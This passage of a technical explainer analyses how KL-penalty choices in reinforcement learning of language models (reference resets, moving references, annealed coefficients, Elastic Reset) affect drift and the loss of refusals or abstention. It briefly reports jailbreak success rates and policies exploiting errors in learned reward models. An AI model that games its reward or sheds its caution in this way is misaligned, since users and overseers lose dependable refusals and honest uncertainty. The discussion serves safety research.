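If the reward doesn't depend on how cautious the model is, the bias that Shenfeld and colleagues describe should help to preserve the model's caution. For example, a reward for correct algebra is unaffected by how the model answers a harmful request, so the model can get the best possible score without changing its refusals. On-policy training has some tendency to find a solution that leaves them unchanged. But, as with the gambles that came with a warning, it tends to favour whatever behaviour was already common, whether or not that behaviour was cautious.

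When guessing earns more reward than abstaining, every optimal policy always guesses, so choosing the one closest to the starting model doesn't preserve its caution. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to some hard questions 90 percent of the time. When it does guess, it is right one time in five and can't tell which guesses are right. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing earns 0.2 on average and abstaining earns 0. The closest optimal policy never abstains but keeps the relative proportions of the original guesses, at a KL of 2.3 nats from the starting model. A KL penalty with a β of 0.1 would have left the model abstaining about 55 percent of the time.

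Changing the reward would do more than either. If the reward subtracted more than 0.25 points for a wrong answer, guessing would earn less than zero on average, and abstaining would be both the best choice and the one closest to the starting model.

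## What do reference resets change in a long run?

Some developers want the stability of a KL penalty without holding the policy near its starting model for the whole run, so they periodically replace the reference model the penalty compares the policy against. DeepSeek used 26 reference models in a single run, and NVIDIA reset its reference whenever training stalled. Other methods move the reference gradually, and at least one moves the policy back instead.

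### What happens at a reset

A run with resets repeats a short cycle:

1. Copy the policy into the reference slot and freeze the copy.
2. Train the policy with a KL penalty measured from that copy.
3. After a set number of steps, or when progress stalls, copy the latest policy into the reference slot.
4. Optionally clear the optimiser's memory, then return to step 2.

Step 3 doesn't change the policy. In the earlier example with five segments, the reset after the second segment takes the logged KL from 0.085 nats to zero, while the gambling rate stays at 28.0 percent and the cumulative drift stays at 0.283 nats. Over a whole run, the logged KL rises between resets and drops to zero at each one, however far the policy has drifted in total.

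The reset changes the next updates. At the end of a converged segment, the penalty's pull towards the reference cancels the reward's push, so the policy stays where it is. Replacing the reference with the current policy removes the pull, so the reward pushes the policy away from the new reference until the two balance again.

Clearing the optimiser's state has a separate effect. Adam scales each parameter's step using running averages of its recent gradients and squared gradients. If the gradients keep changing sign, as they often do when a run stalls, the averages keep the steps small. Once the averages are cleared, the first step moves each parameter by about the full learning rate. This could help a stalled run make progress again even if the reference stayed the same.

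### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experiment in teaching a base model to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The run lasted 10,400 steps, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Each step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, so the run used about 5.3 million responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

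DeepSeek set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each batch of 8,192 responses supplied 16 training steps, so the sampling policy changed every 16 steps, while the reference stayed fixed for 25 batches.

DeepSeek said it updated the reference because a policy can diverge significantly from its initial reference over thousands of steps. The updates were meant to balance exploration against stable training. *DAPO* raises the same concern about divergence but removes the penalty altogether. In its explanation, DeepSeek doesn't cite an experiment comparing updating the reference with removing the penalty, or comparing either with a fixed reference.

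A run of 10,400 steps with a reset every 400 steps has 26 segments. If every segment converged, then under the β/i rule the end point would match that of a single run against the starting model with a coefficient of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004.

Resets hardly matter when the difference in reward is large. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, one converged segment would already multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by exp(1,000). Resets matter more for habits that raise the reward only slightly. Suppose a habit appears in one response in a million, and responses with it receive 0.001 more reward on average. One converged segment would raise its frequency to 2.7 in a million, and a fixed reference would hold it there. With a reset after each segment, the habit would appear in more than 99.999 percent of responses after 26 segments. The local drifts would sum to at most 1 nat, while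 the cumulative drift would be 13.8 nats.

### Why 0.00004 isn't a measurement

The β/i rule assumes that the available responses and their rewards stay the same throughout. DeepSeek changed the available responses at step 8,200, in the middle of the 21st segment, when it doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy then jumped. GRPO also rescales rewards, so the same difference in reward has a different effect on easy and hard questions. DeepSeek also doesn't show that 400 steps were enough for a segment to converge.

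GRPO's penalty isn't quite the one in the formula, either. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, explain that its usual estimator gives the right value for KL(policy || reference) but, on average, the gradient of KL(reference || policy). For a single choice, the best policy under this reversed penalty is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the $40 question, with β at 0.1, one segment would end with the model gambling 22.4 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent. Five segments would end at 91 percent, but a single run at one-fifth of β would end at 81 percent. Resets still let the policy go further under the reversed penalty, but dividing β by the number of segments no longer gives the exact end point.

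### The later stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used the same β and the same 400-step schedule in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, which followed R1-Zero. It set the clipping range ε to 10 there, instead of the typical 0.2. At that setting, clipping has no effect until a token's probability has grown elevenfold since the model generated the batch, and it never limits how far a probability can fall. The KL penalty was therefore one of the few explicit restraints left, and its reference was reset every 400 steps.

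Neither run is strong evidence about whether resets erode caution. R1-Zero began as a base model, which may have had few refusals to lose. DeepSeek trained R1 for harmlessness in a later stage, using a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". That reward directly supports refusing harmful requests, so the refusals don't depend on the reference to preserve them.

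### NVIDIA's resets when training stalled

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project used resets to keep improving a reasoning model. In a follow-up report, *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly three weeks if they ran continuously.

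They kept a KL penalty with a β of 0.0001. They thought the argument that reasoning models must move far from their starting point applies mainly to base models, and their model already wrote coherent reasoning. They found that a small penalty kept training stable and slowed entropy collapse, in which a model concentrates its probability on a few responses and stops exploring alternatives.

Liu and colleagues write that they reset the reference because the KL term may increasingly dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. They don't show the KL term separately from the rest of the loss, and the claim is surprising because the KL coefficient, β, is only 0.0001. With GRPO's usual estimator, the penalty's average push on a token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is β times the difference between the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference, so it can't exceed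 0.0001.

The penalty could still dominate once the reward provides almost no gradient, or when the policy samples one of the rare tokens to which GRPO's estimator gives a very large weight. Even with this small β, a token that is 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference gets a weight of about 1, comparable to an ordinary weight from the reward.

DeepSeek reset the reference model on a fixed timetable, whereas NVIDIA's researchers watched scores on a validation set and usually reset it when these fell sharply or stopped improving. At each reset, they also cleared the optimiser's memory and often changed other settings.

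| Run | Main change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none; training began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens | scores improved, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | reference and optimiser reset | scores improved again |
| 3 | instruction-following problems added | responses suddenly grew longer as the model repeated answers |
| 4 and 5 | lower reward for responses that didn't end properly | responses became shorter, and gains later levelled off |
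| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, with two resets | scores and response lengths rose |
| 8 | limit raised to about 16,000 tokens, with 16 responses per prompt | small gains on hard mathematics and larger gains elsewhere |

Over the whole training process, average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format. The original model often put its answers in a mathematical box instead of the required tags, so it scored poorly even on simple arithmetic.

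### What NVIDIA's comparisons isolate

When Liu and colleagues simply continued training at the end of run 1, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset the reference and the optimiser and kept the other settings, training recovered. This is reasonable evidence that the combined reset helped, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. To find out, they would have needed to reset each one alone, in separate runs from the same checkpoint. A run that removed the penalty at that point would also have shown whether the new reference did more than weaken the old constraint.

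Another comparison does isolate the penalty. Entropy fell rapidly in standard GRPO with β at zero. Setting β to 0.0001 reduced the drop, as did raising the upper clipping limit or adding a bonus for keeping entropy near a target. The penalty was therefore useful for exploration but not the only solution, and the experiment doesn't test resets.

The effect of resets alone is even harder to isolate in the later runs, because the data, reward or number of responses also changed. The β/i rule also fits this process poorly, since it assumes that every segment has the same reward.

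Resetting the reference in response to trouble risks preserving a loss of caution. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA sometimes saw a plateau together with a sudden increase in KL, which can mean that the policy's behaviour has changed abruptly. Resetting to the current policy at that point makes the changed behaviour the new reference, while copying an earlier checkpoint would avoid this. Their validation set covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and one logic puzzle, so they could have missed a loss of refusals or abstention when deciding to reset.

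### References that follow the policy gradually

A moving-average reference replaces the sudden jumps with many small ones. In Zhang and Ba's method, the reference's weights move 1 percent of the way towards the policy's weights every ten steps, so half of the original reference remains in the average after about 690 steps. They set β to 0.001.

As with the moving average in Pixelis, the logged KL can level off while the policy keeps moving, and their analysis gives a formula for the effect. Suppose the reward pushes the weights in one direction with a constant gradient g, and the average updates at every step. The distance between the policy and its reference settles at

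lag = α · g / ((1 − η) + α · β · λ)

Here α is the learning rate, η is the share of the old average that each update keeps, and λ measures how sharply the KL rises in that direction. Once the lag is constant, both models still move by (1 − η) times the lag at every step.

For example, suppose the reward alone would move the weights by 1 unit per step, η is 0.99 and α · β · λ is 0.01. The reference's lag behind the policy settles at 50 units, after which both advance by half a unit per step. After 10,000 steps, the policy is about 5,025 units from its starting weights. With a fixed reference and the same β, it would have stopped at 100 units.

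In this approximation, KL grows with the square of the distance, so the run with the moving reference would log only a quarter as much KL as the run with the fixed reference, but its policy would be about fifty times further from the start. In practice, the gradient changes direction and weakens as the model learns the task, so a real policy may not move nearly that far.

Moving references have performed well on the trained tasks. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy on seven test sets was 31.2 percent with ordinary GRPO and 34.8 percent with a moving reference. A more precise KL calculation raised this to more than 42 percent, so the calculation accounted for most of the total improvement. They also found that full training needed some penalty to avoid collapse.

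WARP, an earlier method for RLHF, also measures KL from a moving average of the policy. Zhang and Ba tested it on the search tasks, where it reached only 10.6 percent. They attribute this to WARP's penalty on whole sequences, which penalizes each token for the divergence of every token after it. A later stage of WARP averages the trained weights with those of the initial model, which can reduce cumulative drift in a way the moving reference alone doesn't.

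### Reference updates in preference training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied the same idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but it derives from the same penalised objective and still has a reference model and a β. Their version, TR-DPO, uses either a soft update, which mixes some of the policy's weights into the reference at every step, or a hard update, which replaces the reference with a copy of the policy after a set number of steps.

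Resetting the reference was expected to reduce over-optimisation. In ordinary DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses often fall during training, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset. The loss also flattens as this happens, which may make the trend hard to reverse. Resetting the reference restores a stronger gradient, so further training can favour the preferred responses.

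The best reset frequency varied across models and datasets. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained for about 1,256 steps on a dialogue dataset. With a hard update every 64 steps, TR-DPO won 29.6 percent of GPT-4's comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 51.0 percent, and the rest were ties. With an update every 512 steps, or only two resets in the run, it won 41.8 percent and lost 34.2 percent. But for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on another dataset, updating every 32 steps worked best, with a length-corrected win rate of 27.7 percent compared with 18.2 percent for DPO. Intervals shorter than 16 steps made training unstable.

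*BPO* (2024) goes further by always using the model that collected the current preference data as the reference. When that model is the latest policy, the reference resets with every new round of data. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves within a round, much like a penalty measured from the sampling policy.

### Keeping some pull towards the starting model

A developer can also update the reference without discarding the initial model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proposes DAR, a method whose target lies between the current policy and the initial model.

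A simple version of this idea limits cumulative drift. Suppose the penalty gives a share w of its weight to the KL from the starting model and the rest to the KL from a reference that the developer keeps resetting. If the policy eventually stops changing between resets, it equals its current reference, and the second KL term has no gradient. The penalty's only remaining gradient is that of the KL from the starting model, with a coefficient of w · β. In the $40 question, with β at 0.1 and an equal split, the gambling rate would stay at or below 28.0 percent however many times the developer reset the reference, whereas with ordinary resets it would approach 100 percent.

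On three datasets, DAR earned more reward for a given amount of KL than the online RLHF methods it was compared with. However, the KL reported for DAR mixes its two penalties, so it isn't directly comparable with KL from the initial model alone. The result therefore doesn't establish that DAR's policies stayed closer to the initial model.

### Elastic Reset moves the policy back

Elastic Reset works in nearly the opposite way to a reference reset, despite the similar name. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, the trainer keeps a moving average of the policy. At each reset, it replaces the policy with this average, which undoes part of the policy's recent progress, and then resets the average to the initial model.

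Resets limit how far the policy drifts. Suppose again that the policy moves 1 unit per step and the average keeps 99 percent of its old value each time. After 100 steps, the policy is 100 units from the start and the average is about 37 units away, so the reset returns the policy to 37 units. If the cycle continues, the policy eventually moves out to 200 units and back to 100 in each cycle. Without resets, it would be 10,000 units away after 100 cycles.

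Real training doesn't follow a straight line at constant speed, and moving the weights back could also remove useful learning. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* reports that the method still achieves higher reward with less drift, and its experiments include a technical question-answering chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Moving back towards a cautious starting model should also restore some lost caution, but measuring only reward and drift doesn't test this.

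| Method | What changes | When | Does the starting model keep any pull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | the policy replaces the reference | every 400 steps | no, after the first reset |
| Liu and colleagues | a recent policy replaces the reference | mostly when progress stalls | no, after the first reset |
| Zhang and Ba | the reference moves 1% towards the policy | every 10 steps | yes, but it fades |
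| Gorbatovski and colleagues, hard update | the policy replaces the reference | every 16 to 1,024 steps | no, after the first reset |
| DAR | the target follows the policy partway | during training | yes |
| Elastic Reset | the average replaces the policy, and the starting model replaces the average | periodically | yes, through the average |

### The missing record of cumulative drift

It is hard to find a reinforcement learning run that both resets its reference and logs KL from the original model throughout. DeepSeek's account of its training schedule doesn't include this KL, and Liu and colleagues discuss KL only relative to the current reference. Elastic Reset's experiments measure drift from the initial model, but their resets change the policy itself.

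The closest evidence comes from preference training. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. They measured the KL between their trained 2.8-billion-parameter models and the original supervised model, and had GPT-4 rate the models' answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. At small KLs, the two methods scored about the same. As the models moved further from the original, DPO's scores fell earlier, while TR-DPO's reached a higher peak.

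TR-DPO with a β of 0.03 ended at about the same KL from the original model as DPO with a β of 0.01. The β/i rule would predict this match, since the run with hard updates had two resets and therefore three segments. But the match is probably partly a coincidence, because the last segment was less than half as long as the others, and the soft version reached about the same KL even though it replaced 60 percent of the reference at every step.

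The same researchers tested their Llama 3 models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One attack succeeded every time against every model, and the best single template from another succeeded on 94 to 99 percent of questions. These rates are too close to 100 percent to reveal much difference between fixed and updated references. The researchers also didn't report results for the models before preference training, so it's unclear whether that training weakened refusals.

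A developer can log cumulative drift with little overhead by keeping the starting model on disk, loading it only at each reset, and using it to score a few hundred fresh responses from the policy. On DeepSeek-R1-Zero's schedule, that would mean one extra measurement every 400 steps.

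## Does lowering the coefficient do the same as resetting the reference?

If every segment converges, resetting the reference and lowering the coefficient β lead to the same optimum. A developer who wants a model to keep improving could therefore lower β and leave the reference alone, which would also keep the cumulative drift visible in the training log. In the most direct test so far, on summarising Reddit posts, lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed but not as well as resetting the reference. The two explanations researchers have offered for the advantage of resets concern how well a model learns to earn reward, not whether it stays cautious.

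### Annealing schedules

Annealing β means lowering it during training on a plan made in advance. An adaptive controller reacts to the measured KL, but an annealing schedule ignores it. A linear schedule subtracts the same amount δ at every step until β reaches a floor:

β = max(β_start − δ · step, β_min)

A 1/i schedule works in stages and divides the starting value by the number of the stage:

β_i = β_1 / i

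Lowering the coefficient and resetting the reference can start and end at the same values but move the model at very different times. In the $40 question, the starting model gambles 5 percent of the time. Suppose each schedule takes β from 0.1 to 0.02 in five stages and every stage converges.

| Stage | β under 1/i | Gambling rate | β under linear | Gambling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 12.5% | 0.10 | 12.5% |
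| 2 | 0.050 | 28.0% | 0.08 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 0.033 | 51.4% | 0.06 | 21.8% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 74.2% | 0.04 | 39.1% |
| 5 | 0.020 | 88.7% | 0.02 | 88.7% |

The optimum depends on 1/β, so each equal cut in β has a larger effect than the one before. Under the linear schedule, half of the final gambling rate appears in the last stage, so a developer who tested the model for caution at the end of stage 4 would miss that increase.

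"Annealing" doesn't always mean a decrease. Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, use it for repeatedly raising the weight on a KL term. They were training variational autoencoders, which compress data into a code and reconstruct the data from it. The KL term in these models tends to vanish during training.

### Few recipes disclose a schedule

Most published recipes for training language models either keep β fixed or set it to zero. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, reports an annealing schedule. It sets β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that.

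On a small Gemma 4 model, this schedule gave about 2 percent better accuracy than training with no penalty at all. Entropy also fell more slowly, from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without a penalty. The unpenalised run lost its variety within 40 steps and stopped improving, while the annealed run was still learning after step 100, when it no longer had a penalty. The experiment didn't include a run with β fixed at 0.005, so the benefit may come from having a penalty early on rather than from lowering it.

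*KDRL* (2025) uses a linear schedule for β and compares it with fixed values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. The schedule performed best overall. However, the KL here is measured from a stronger teacher model that the policy is learning to imitate. Lowering β therefore gradually ends the imitation, whereas in an ordinary run it lets the policy move further from its own starting point.

It also matters whether a schedule stops at a small positive value or at zero, as the example of gambles with and without a warning showed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws the same contrast and notes that, without any penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start.

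### Fixed, annealed and reset

According to *Scaling Up RL*, resets help because the KL term comes to dominate the loss. Ackermann and colleagues reasoned that if this were the main reason, a smaller β should work just as well, whether it was small from the start or lowered gradually. They tested both on summaries of Reddit posts.

As in the study by Gao and colleagues, a "gold" reward model, here with 8 billion parameters, stood in for human judges. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries to train a separate reward model, and later judged the policies' summaries against reference summaries. The researchers tuned β separately for each method. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tried fixed values from 0.03 to 0.08, and values from 0.2 to 0.4 for runs that reset the reference every 200 steps.

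With that Pythia model, no fixed β matched the gold score of resets. The 1/i schedule, with KL still measured from the starting model, did clearly better than a fixed β but worse than resets. Unusually for work on resets, the researchers plotted gold score against KL from the starting model, so we can tell that greater drift doesn't fully explain the advantage of resets over a fixed β.

They compared fixed coefficients with resets on more models, and also on AlpacaFarm. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

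| Task | Model | Fixed β | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% |

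Resets gave large gains for three of the four summarisation models. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one with a fixed β. On AlpacaFarm, resets made little difference to the two smaller models and lowered the win rate of the largest by 3.6 points.

In the three full repeats of the AlpacaFarm process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets won 22.3, 27.1 and 42.4 percent of comparisons, averaging 30.6 percent, compared with 30.4 percent for the fixed penalty. The 3-billion-parameter runs may have been too short for resets to help, since they lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval. But the results don't support a general rule that resets are better.

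### The same target with a weaker pull

Some difference between the schedule and resets is to be expected even in theory. Let π_i be the optimum of stage i, which both methods share if the earlier stages converged. By the same rearrangement that gave the optimum for a fixed β, the two objectives at that stage are

with resets: constant − β · KL(π || π_i)

with the schedule: constant − (β/i) · KL(π || π_i)

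Both methods have the same target, but in stage i, lowering the coefficient pulls the policy towards it i times more weakly than resetting the reference does. With the lowered coefficient, the penalty for moving away from the starting model still cancels four-fifths of the reward's push at the start of the fifth stage. A reset removes that penalty, so the reward's full push acts on the policy at first.

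This alone has only a small effect in the $40 question. If each of five stages lasts long enough for plain gradient ascent to cover half of the first stage's change in log-odds, both methods end with the model gambling a little over 70 percent of the time, within about two percentage points of each other. The schedule partly makes up for its weaker pull because its later targets don't depend on how far the policy has moved. With resets, a stage that falls short of its target also moves the next target back.

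In real training, a batch of responses gives only a rough estimate of the gradient, and the sampling errors push the policy off course in either method. As the schedule lowers β, the KL penalty corrects these errors more weakly.

Ackermann and colleagues computed the penalty by putting the TRL library's standard estimator in the loss. On average, this applies the reversed penalty that Zhang and Ba describe, so the β/i rule isn't exact. The schedule and the resets may therefore not have had quite the same optimum, which could account for part of the gap between the two methods.

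### Flat optima and the accuracy of the reward model

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage of resets to the shape of the reward around the policy. A learned reward model can give very high scores to a narrow group of responses that aren't really better. They argue that such errors tend to form sharp peaks, where a small change to a response greatly lowers its score but barely affects its real quality. A policy in a flat region of the reward, where similar responses get similar scores, is less likely to be exploiting such an error.

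They make the argument precise for pairs of similar responses. Suppose two responses are at most a distance δ apart, and their true rewards can differ by at most L times that distance. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are this close and yet get scores from the reward model that differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. Then

extra prediction loss ≥ 2 · [ σ(K) − σ(Lδ) ]² · P

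The left side measures how much worse the reward model predicts people's preferences than the true reward would. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. For example, if the true rewards of two near-identical summaries differ by 0.1, people prefer the better one 52.5 percent of the time. A reward model that scores the better one 2 points higher predicts 88 percent. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the extra loss is at least 0.025 nats.

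In the rest of the argument, a small gradient during training indicates a flat region of the model's parameters, which under some assumptions makes sharp differences between similar responses rare. These assumptions, which include normally distributed actions and a smoothly changing reward, suit robots better than language models because text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance.

The measurements fit the account reasonably well. After each reset in a Pythia run, the gradient grew suddenly and the reward rose fast. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, as did the amount of reward the policy lost under random perturbations of its parameters and the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's current responses. On this account, the long period of small gradients at the end of a segment moves the policy to a region where the reward model is more accurate, and the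 next reset anchors it there. An annealed penalty still pulls towards the starting model, so it does nothing to hold the policy in the region it has just reached.

This also explains why the researchers reset the reference every 200 steps instead of as soon as the reward stalled. Longer segments gave a better trade-off between gold score and drift, but 400-step segments took too much computing time.

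A more direct test replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. On AlpacaFarm, this raised the win rates of the three models to 18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 percent, higher than with either a fixed KL penalty or resets. This is good evidence that flat regions are worth seeking, but weaker evidence that resets work by finding them.

In the repeated AlpacaFarm runs, resets beat the fixed penalty only in the run with the most accurate reward model and did slightly worse in the other two. This is weak evidence against the idea that resets mainly protect against errors in the reward model, because they should then help most when that model is weak. With three runs, the pattern could easily be chance.

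### How a model can lose its best answers while its reward rises

The other explanation doesn't need any error in the reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study whether training can efficiently make use of good answers that the starting model already gives some of the time. They measure this by coverage:

C(π) = average over prompts of 1 / π(best responses)

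For a single prompt, C is the expected number of attempts the model needs to produce a response with the highest possible reward. If the model does so one time in six, C is 6. A lower C means better coverage.

Huang and colleagues construct a simple case, with one prompt, in which coverage gets much worse even though the reward rises. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. The second-best has a reward of 0.997 and a starting probability of 1/3. A thousand responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining probability of 1/2.

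Plain policy gradient training, known as REINFORCE, changes the logit of each response in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

The average reward is about 0.5 at first, so both good responses gain. But the nearly best response is twice as common, and its logit rises about twice as fast. As the worthless responses disappear, most of their probability goes to the nearly best one. The average reward climbs towards 0.997 while the best response becomes rarer. By then, the best response is only slightly better than average and the model hardly ever produces it, so there is almost no gradient to raise its probability again. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

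### Why a weak penalty acts too late

Their Theorem 2.1 shows that a fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. It assumes that every response has its own logit, that the gradients are exact, and that the learning rate α is at most 1/5. Choose any ε up to 1/64. Then there is a problem with one prompt, rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting coverage of at most 6, such that the following holds for every fixed β, including zero. If the policy comes within ε of the best possible reward by step T and stays there, then at some earlier step t its coverage was

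C(π_t) = exp( Θ(1/√ε) )

and the number of steps is

T = Ω( C(π_t) / (α√ε) )

Here Θ means "equal up to constant factors" and Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". In the example above, ε is 0.001. With the paper's constants, the probability of the best response must then fall from one in six to less than one in 380 before it recovers, and training needs at least 680 steps. When ε is 0.0001, the probability falls below one in ten billion and training needs at least 57 billion steps.

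A stronger penalty would limit the fall, but it would also prevent the model from getting close enough to the best reward. To come within 0.001 of it, the policy can give the nearly best response at most a third of the time, because each use costs 0.003. The best response must therefore become at least twice as likely as the nearly best one, having started half as likely. That multiplies the odds by four, and under a fixed penalty it requires

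exp(0.003/β) ≥ 4, or β ≤ 0.0022

A penalty this weak has much less effect than the reward early in training, when good responses score about 0.5 above average. Even if the best response has become a thousand times rarer, the penalty adds only about 0.015 to its effective reward. The update is then multiplied by the response's tiny probability.

The theorem describes a worst case, and a model stuck on the nearly best response loses only 0.003 in reward. The very long delays arise when a developer insists on gaining the last fraction of a point.

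### Strong penalties with resets

Huang and colleagues show that resets avoid this dilemma. Their framework, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), trains the policy in segments. Each segment uses a strong penalty measured from the policy at its start, and the resulting policy becomes the new reference. The target of each segment is close to its starting policy and easy to reach. Improvements accumulate because the reference moves, so β doesn't have to be small.

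If every segment reaches its exact target, the best responses never become less likely from one segment to the next, and after t segments

shortfall in reward ≤ β · ln C(starting model) / t

With a β of 1 and a starting coverage of 6, 180 segments are enough to guarantee a shortfall below 0.01.

Real training only approximates each target. Theorem 3.1 covers this case if the KL from each segment's result to its target stays below a tolerance. The shortfall is then at most β · ln(2C)/T after T segments. For most prompts, the model also keeps giving a best response at least half as often as the starting model did.

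With 100 segments and a starting coverage of 6, the tolerance is about 0.00000005 nats, which is extremely strict. This is a sufficient condition, so looser training may still work, but we can't assume that the guarantee covers the long runs by DeepSeek and NVIDIA. The full bounds on training time also assume a simplified model in which training adjusts only a linear layer on top of frozen features.

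In a small numerical example, the best response has a reward of 1 and starts with probability 1/16, another has a reward of 0.8 and starts with probability 1/3, and a hundred worthless responses share the rest. Huang and colleagues gave the fixed-reference run the strongest penalty that still allowed a reward slightly above 0.99, a β of about 0.042. With resets, they could use a β of about 1.28.

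| Method | Steps to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 520 |

Neither the theorem nor this example includes an annealed β. A slow enough schedule should also avoid the collapse. If it starts with a strong penalty and every stage converges, it passes through the same series of optima as the run with resets, and the best response becomes more likely at each of them. Annealing takes longer, because the pull in stage i is i times weaker than with resets. With a constant learning rate, 100 stages run to the same accuracy would take roughly 50 times as long as 100 segments with resets. A higher learning rate could make up for this if the gradients were exact, but with sampled responses it would also magnify the noise. Coverage collapse is therefore a strong reason to avoid a small fixed β, but only a practical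 reason to avoid annealing.

### Which explanation fits the experiments?

The explanations make different predictions about training reward. Coverage collapse slows progress towards the best training reward, so a run with a fixed reference should lag in training reward. Under the flat-optimum account, two runs can earn the same training reward and still differ in true quality.

The summarisation results fit the flat-optimum account better. When Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at a β of 0.3 with a fixed β of 0.06, only the gold scores differed clearly. The match was slightly off, because the comparison came after six segments, for which the equivalent coefficient is 0.05. They also found that resets didn't consistently help DPO, and suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit.

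Coverage collapse is the more natural explanation when the reward reliably checks the answer, as in much of the training by NVIDIA and DeepSeek. The training reward then matches the true reward, but the model may still lose rare correct solutions. Huang and colleagues connect their theory to both projects. The connection is plausible but untested, because neither project measured whether coverage collapsed without resets.

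The advice on how often to reset also differs. In the numerical example, training was much faster with resets every 10 steps than every 100, while the summarisation runs did better with longer segments between resets. These results are compatible because the example measures steps towards a known reward with exact gradients, whereas the aim in the summarisation runs was to avoid errors in a learned reward. Both mechanisms could operate in the same run.

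### High-reward answers and cautious answers

Neither the summarisation experiments nor the theory measures whether a model is cautious, for example whether it refuses harmful requests or admits that it doesn't know something. The gold model in the experiments scored summaries of Reddit posts, and the theory defines the best responses by their reward alone.

If the reward favours gambling, preserving coverage means preserving the model's probability of gambling. In the $40 question, the starting model gambles 5 percent of the time, so its coverage is 20. After five converged segments, it gambles 88.7 percent of the time and its coverage has improved to 1.13. By the standard of Huang and colleagues, this run succeeds at every step, even though the sure $40 falls from 95 percent of answers to 11 percent.

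The guarantee would preserve cautious answers if they earned the highest reward. For example, if the reward penalizes wrong answers enough, "I don't know" is the best response to a question the model can't answer reliably. The model would then keep abstaining at least half as often as before on most such prompts. But the guarantee covers the best responses as a group, so if a refusal and a harmless but evasive answer tie for the highest reward, the refusal could disappear as long as the evasive answer replaced it.

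Flat optima could help in a similarly limited way. If a reward model overrates confident guesses only when they contain certain phrases, the error is sharp, and training that avoids sharp peaks may avoid learning to guess. The method offers no protection if the reward model slightly prefers confidence everywhere, because that error is flat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that seeking flat regions could even encourage a policy to exploit such errors.

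The choice between methods can also affect how cautious a model is when training stops, because the methods work at different speeds. Suppose that in the numerical example the response worth 1 is a bold answer and the response worth 0.8 is a cautious one. The fixed-reference run almost always gives the cautious answer for thousands of steps. Resets are meant to cure this coverage collapse, but here the collapse preserves caution. Both runs eventually give the bold answer at least 95 percent of the time. But if a developer stopped training at step 3,000, the run with resets would already have produced a bold model, while the fixed-reference run would still almost always give the cautious answer.

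## Can a small KL hide a large loss of caution?

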